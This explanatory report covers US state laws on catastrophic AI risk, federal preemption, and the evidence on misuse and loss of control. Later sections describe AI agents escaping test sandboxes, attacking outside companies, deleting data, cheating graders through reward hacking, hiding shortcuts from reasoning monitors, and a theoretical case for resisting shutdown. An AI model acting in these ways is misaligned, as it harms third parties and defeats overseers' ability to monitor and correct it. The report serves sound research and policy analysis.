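# The case that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and why advocates want US states to regulate it before Congress does

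## What the dispute is about and how the United States divides lawmaking

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), a law about the risk that the most capable artificial intelligence systems could contribute to deaths and damage on a very large scale. At the signing, Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). She said the law's purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

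California had enacted a similar law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York had followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Congress has passed no law on the subject. Dougherty reported that the three states have roughly 20% of the US population but, by lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the US AI market. Each state's law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That includes practically every major developer in the world. Supporters hope the laws will become a de facto national standard, which companies follow across the country because following different rules in different states would cost more.

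### Two separate questions

People who argue about these laws are often arguing about both how dangerous advanced AI is and which level of government should regulate it. They could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether regulation should come from the states or Congress.

Someone can believe that an AI model might help a terrorist build a biological weapon and still want the federal government, with its intelligence agencies and weapons scientists, to write the only rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft bill in March 2026 that comes close to this position. According to National Law Review, it would displace state laws on managing catastrophic risk from the most advanced models but let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers for harm. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a representative of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told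 an Illinois senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was "well-positioned to lead on frontier safety", citing its resources and expertise, but the company still supported the Illinois bill.

A person can also consistently find talk of AI catastrophe far-fetched and still object when Congress takes power away from the states, because the same federal bill can override state laws on other subjects. Blackburn's draft, for example, would also displace most state laws on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness.

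A person can support the state laws without believing that states regulate better than the federal government. At the signing of the Illinois law, Pritzker complained that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and had not done so. Someone who shares that view could defend the Illinois law now and still welcome a good federal law later. Their disagreement with people who want only Congress to act is therefore partly about timing, and about what should happen to the state laws once Congress acts.

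### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

The three laws apply to frontier models, which are a subset of foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad range of data, built to produce general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Under these laws, a foundation model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations to train it. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

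The number is easier to grasp from the way training works. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In the first and usually longest stage of training, computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers commonly estimate that this costs about six operations per weight for every token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Total training compute is therefore roughly

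6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

A model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is 1.02 × 10^26. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that threshold.

Developers must add later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications to the total from that first run, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also stresses. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

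Legislators care about what a model can do, but measuring the computation used to train it has practical advantages. SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) tells California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year against three criteria. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets all three fairly well, because a company has to plan for chips and electricity before it starts training, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also helps avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which the California legislature said it wanted to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations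 for some of its obligations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, and so covers more models.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring said a handful of models exceeded it and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will presumably be far behind the frontier by then. The Trump administration set no fixed number in its executive order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models, and instead left the director of the National Security Agency to choose the threshold.

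The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### What the laws mean by catastrophic risk

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

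- give expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition is the same, and so is the one in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three "virtually identical".

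The definition concerns a risk, so a developer has to assess and manage it before anyone is hurt. It covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which includes models a company has never released, such as one that only its own staff use or one whose weights a thief might copy from a server. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the sole cause, so a group that did its own laboratory work with expert guidance from a model could still fall within the definition. Property includes intangible property, but the Illinois law excludes lost equity value, so a fall in share prices does not count towards the billion dollars.

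The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so ten thousand separate frauds, or the slow loss of jobs across an industry, would fall outside it however large the total. The statutes require both a harm of that size and one of the three kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists all four as alternatives. Because of the condition about human oversight, a cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervised an AI model through each step would not, on a plain reading, meet the second item on the list, even if the damage passed $1 billion.

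There are three exclusions. The first covers information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a textbook counts as a source but a rival's chatbot does not. This exclusion puts the focus on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI model compared with the tools already available. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

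### State and federal powers

American states have a general power to govern, which the Supreme Court calls the police power. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that this power extends far beyond policing to public health, safety and welfare. It is the basis for restaurant inspections, building codes and the three AI laws.

Congress has no such general power. It needs a power that the Constitution grants, and for AI the obvious one is the power over commerce among the states, because developers sell the same service nationwide. That power is broad. A unanimous Supreme Court held in *United States v. Darby* (1941), quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, that states can neither enlarge nor diminish it by using their own powers. Congress and a state can therefore both regulate the same developer. If their rules conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy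 Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and it displaces the state law. Lawyers call this preemption.

Preemption takes three main forms.

- Express preemption occurs when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act bars state laws relating to airlines' prices, routes and services, so Illinois cannot cap the fare from Chicago to Denver.
- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer no room for the states. Locomotive equipment is such a field. A state cannot order railways to fit a safety device of its own choosing, even if the device would be compatible with every federal rule.
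- Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked an injured driver's claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems.

Courts look first to what Congress intended. They have sometimes also presumed that federal law does not displace the states' police powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". This presumption should help state safety laws, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently.

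No comprehensive federal statute yet exists to displace state laws on frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and the next month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard meant to override state laws. Crowell & Moring thought it unclear whether such a standard could do so unless Congress had clearly delegated that power. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating.

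Congress has far more power than the president to preempt state laws, but that power has limits. When Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

### Floors and ceilings

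A federal law can leave some state laws on its subject in place. It can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. The Clean Water Act, for example, preempts pollution standards weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones, according to ChangeLab Solutions. Congress usually creates a floor by adding a savings clause, a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption, according to Duke University (2022). A federal law can instead set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses' operations that add to or differ from the federal ones.

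The choice between a floor and a ceiling can matter as much as the content of the federal rule. Suppose Congress copied California's law word for word. Illinois could keep its additional requirement of yearly independent audits if the federal law were a floor, but would lose it if the law were a ceiling.

A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. The one senators considered in 2025 would have suspended most state AI laws without replacing them with federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that paired a federal framework with three years of preemption.

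The states have made some provision for a federal law. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it follows a federal rule that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, as long as that rule also requires independent audits. California has a similar provision, but it covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents to the state.

### Main dates

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, and then convenes the expert group whose report led to SB 53, according to the California State Assembly.
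- July 2025: The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, a tally given by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. It takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order seeking a single national standard.
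- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act. Amendments follow on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- 20 March 2026: The White House issues a framework urging Congress to adopt a federal AI rulebook, in the summary of Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).
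- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate in the midterm elections, with at least 54 Senate seats by the count of Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

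## How people could use advanced AI to cause mass harm

Writers on AI safety use "misuse" to mean deliberately using a model to do harm. A terrorist who got a chatbot's help with a weapon would be misusing it, as would a criminal who told a model to break into a hospital's network. The term does not cover harm that no user intended, such as the incidents in 2026 when models entered outside companies' systems during tests.

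### The argument step by step

The argument that misuse could be catastrophic has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill stops most of them.
3. AI models can supply some of the missing skill.
4. Safeguards will not stop everyone who looks for that help.

In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. This history shows why many people accept that some groups want to cause mass harm but few have the skill to do it. People who worry about misuse fear that a similar group could now ask an AI model what it was doing wrong. But an attacker also needs materials and time, and has to avoid the police, and a chatbot helps less with those.

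Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people would attempt an attack and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If AI raises each person's chance tenfold, to 0.1%, the expected number rises to 1. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to about 63%. Each attacker would still have a 99.9% chance of failing, so a model could add a lot of danger while being of little use to almost everyone who tried to misuse it.

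Safeguards would reduce the added danger but not remove it. Suppose they deny AI help to 90% of the attackers. Those 900 people would have the same chance as before AI and account for 0.09 expected attacks, while the 100 who get help would account for 0.1. The total of 0.19 is far below the 1 expected without safeguards, but nearly double the 0.1 expected without AI.

Nobody knows the real inputs. With ten would-be attackers instead of 1,000, the expected number would be only 0.01 even after the tenfold rise. The tenfold rise is also a large assumption, and the one researchers have been best able to test.

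### Biological weapons

A common objection is that chatbots add nothing to the information already in textbooks, journals and websites. Uplift trials test this by randomly assigning people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, then giving both groups the same tasks. Because both groups can look up what is public online, any difference in their results measures what AI adds.

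The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or other laboratory training. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

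AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the three core tasks, which was the main result. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success is less likely with AI) to 2.62.

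The trial supports the premise that skill is a serious obstacle. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. The trial gives much weaker support to the premise that AI supplies the skill. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks was a 1.32-fold improvement, which in the invented example would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to about 0.13.

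But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants with AI also got further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than participants without AI. That could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks. However, the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

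AI helped novices far more when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the sets, the study also had scores from experts who had used the internet without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

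OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), on which the experts averaged about 22% and o3 scored about 44%.

The objection about public information is therefore wrong for problems that people can solve at a desk, where novices did much better with AI than with the internet. It was fairly accurate for hands-on work with mid-2025 models.

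Developers began tightening their safeguards before the laboratory trial started. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections meant to keep it from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar step for biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

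Both companies acted before anyone had shown that AI made novices more successful in a laboratory, and the trial then found little sign that it did. Advocates of regulation can reply that the evidence will always lag behind the newest models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. A critic can answer that this reasoning would justify precautions against any new model, whatever the last trial found.

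It is also unclear how much a given uplift would increase the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of biology experts and people with excellent forecasting records. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. In the invented example, a fivefold rise in each attacker's chance would mean five times as many attacks. The forecasters' lower figure makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

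Trials with novices also leave out the people who may be most dangerous. A trained biologist has the practical skills most participants lacked, and could use AI to work faster or attempt something harder. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, let experts test and refine far more biological designs than before. The same agents can also do some of the design work, which opens it to more people.

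### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is stronger. A model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, so its user does not have to learn any hands-on skills.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the testers left no deliberate weak route for the model to find.

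*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its test ranges.

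In April 2026 the best models had struggled with a much easier network called The Last Ones. It was small and weakly defended, with a planted 32-step route that the AI Security Institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

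| Model | Simulated network | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weak defences, planted route) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (stronger defences, no planted route) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two networks differ too much to compare directly, and the institute cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. The fairest comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. It failed on the same network every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that even that model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

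The test had several limits. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results mainly indicate what someone could do with a model whose safeguards had been removed or evaded, not what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so nobody knows whether the models would have escaped detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems. Thesis9 points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

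Another evaluator's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that the model succeeded in all of the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on tasks that required evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets.

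OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety rules. Under those rules, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute thought its results supported the rating, particularly on the second criterion. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

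A single cyberattack can cause damage on the scale that the state laws define as catastrophic, though breaking into one company's network falls far short of that. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the US government attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, ten times the laws' threshold. The worry is that advanced AI could let groups without a state's resources carry out such an attack.

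### Attacks that have already happened

When Illinois enacted SB 315, its sponsor in the state house, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were not theoretical. Dougherty quoted him as saying that "we have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and that people had used AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. In the quoted remarks, Didech did not identify either event or give evidence of how much AI had contributed.

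Even if both are accurate, they are weak evidence of catastrophic risk as his own law defines it. A chatbot that inspires a shooting has not given expert help with any of the weapons the law lists, acted on its own, or escaped anyone's control. The attack on the utility would qualify only if the model had worked without meaningful human oversight and the harm had reached the law's thresholds. The two cases would support the more modest claim that people already use AI to do harm.

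There is better evidence that hackers are using AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents, often with cheap models that anyone can download. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

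Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly said he expected many more incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So far, AI seems to have helped hackers mainly by making attacks faster and cheaper, which still adds to the danger. In the invented example, ten attempts per attacker would raise the expected number of successes as much as making each attempt ten times as likely to work.

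### Safeguards and downloadable models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter conversations, and ban suspicious users. These measures have improved. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a model refuses 91.5% of requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries ten different tricks has about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, a serious attack would need many answers, and the company might notice and close the account. But Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices in biology despite the safeguards on the models they used.

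Downloadable models are harder to protect from misuse. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run and modify a copy. This lets a hospital keep patients' data on its own machines, for example, and lets outside researchers study how the model works. But the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

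For now, the best downloadable models are less capable than the best closed ones. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. During the lag, defenders with access to the closed models can look for security flaws and fix them.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap between closed and downloadable models stayed the same, a downloadable model as good at hacking as Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the AI Security Institute cautioned that its figures do not predict whether downloadable models will match the unusually large advances that closed models have made since April 2026.

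According to the institute, no current method guarantees that a downloadable model is safe, but developers could reduce the risk by combining several methods, such as safeguards, audits, limits on access and changes to how they train the model.

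## How people could lose control of advanced AI

An AI system can also do harm that no user asked for. The most serious form is loss of control, in which the system acts against its developers' or users' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This does not include faults that staff could end by switching off a computer.

Discussions of the subject often refer to a model's goals. A goal here means a result that the model keeps working towards despite obstacles. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, whether or not it has feelings about the game.

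### The argument and the evidence for each step

Advocates argue that training does not guarantee that a model ends up with the goals its developers intended. In their view, a capable agent pursues whatever goals it has, and many goals give it a reason to resist correction. Tests may not reveal the problem in time, and the resulting failure could be irreversible.

Researchers have often observed that training can produce the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, a computer scores what the model does and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A model meant to learn to write working software might instead learn to make the software's tests pass, and its scores would not reveal the difference until it met a faulty test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its developers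 did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

Making an AI more capable does not automatically correct a wrong goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His claim is only about what is possible, and a critic could reply that today's models learn from human writing, so the training that makes them capable also teaches them what people value. But in 2026 some models described a rule correctly and still broke it.

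The idea that AI systems would have a reason to resist correction under many different goals rests mostly on theory. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any task. In a simple model of this reasoning, an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first one time in ten, so staying on is better for the agent under 90% of possible goals. If staying on gives the agent n outcomes to choose from, the share is n/(n + 1), which rises as the agent becomes able to do more.

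Developers do not choose goals at random, however. They can train a model to accept being switched off, which would move that outcome up its ranking. The calculation shows how resistance could arise without anyone designing it, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely that is in a real model.

Direct evidence, including from the incidents of 2026, shows that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. The final step in the argument, that a failure could be irreversible, is still theoretical, and none of the incidents below ended in a lasting loss of control. Developers can normally stop a model by shutting down the computers it runs on. That would no longer work if the model had copied its weights to machines the developers did not control, and a shutdown would be very disruptive if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on the model.

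### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether agents running on several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from communicating with one another. The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought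 it would help them cheat on the test, and because they tended to help other agents.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but this did not improve their scores.

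OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. This supports the first step of the argument. But some agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September.

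All four occurred in hacking exercises that the same outside company had built. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Its instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

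| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
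| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |

Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. The company found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It later searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found none as serious as these four.

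The September assessment also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's congressional website. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

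In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

### OpenAI's pause in September

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the new procedures required staff to pause a run if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

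On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The model appears to have done little with its access. The breach matters more because OpenAI had just rebuilt its defences. The company admitted, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it had justified continuing to train by assuming the model could not reach the live internet.

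OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company changed. It now trains these models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out, to find weaknesses first. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI did not claim that a breach was now impossible, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

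Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents since July besides the September breach. Some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. California sued the company in November over at least 80 escapes from test environments.

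### Why tests and monitoring can miss the problem

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI's tests also missed new kinds of failure in a model built to work for long periods. The company paused access when limited use by its own staff revealed them, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

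Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers also use automated monitors to scan that text for signs of trouble. In October 2026 Google described how training can make the text less informative. In a small training run, not part of any model it released, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

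If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number then rose in line with those signs, it would have taken 126 by the end. The number it left out of its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

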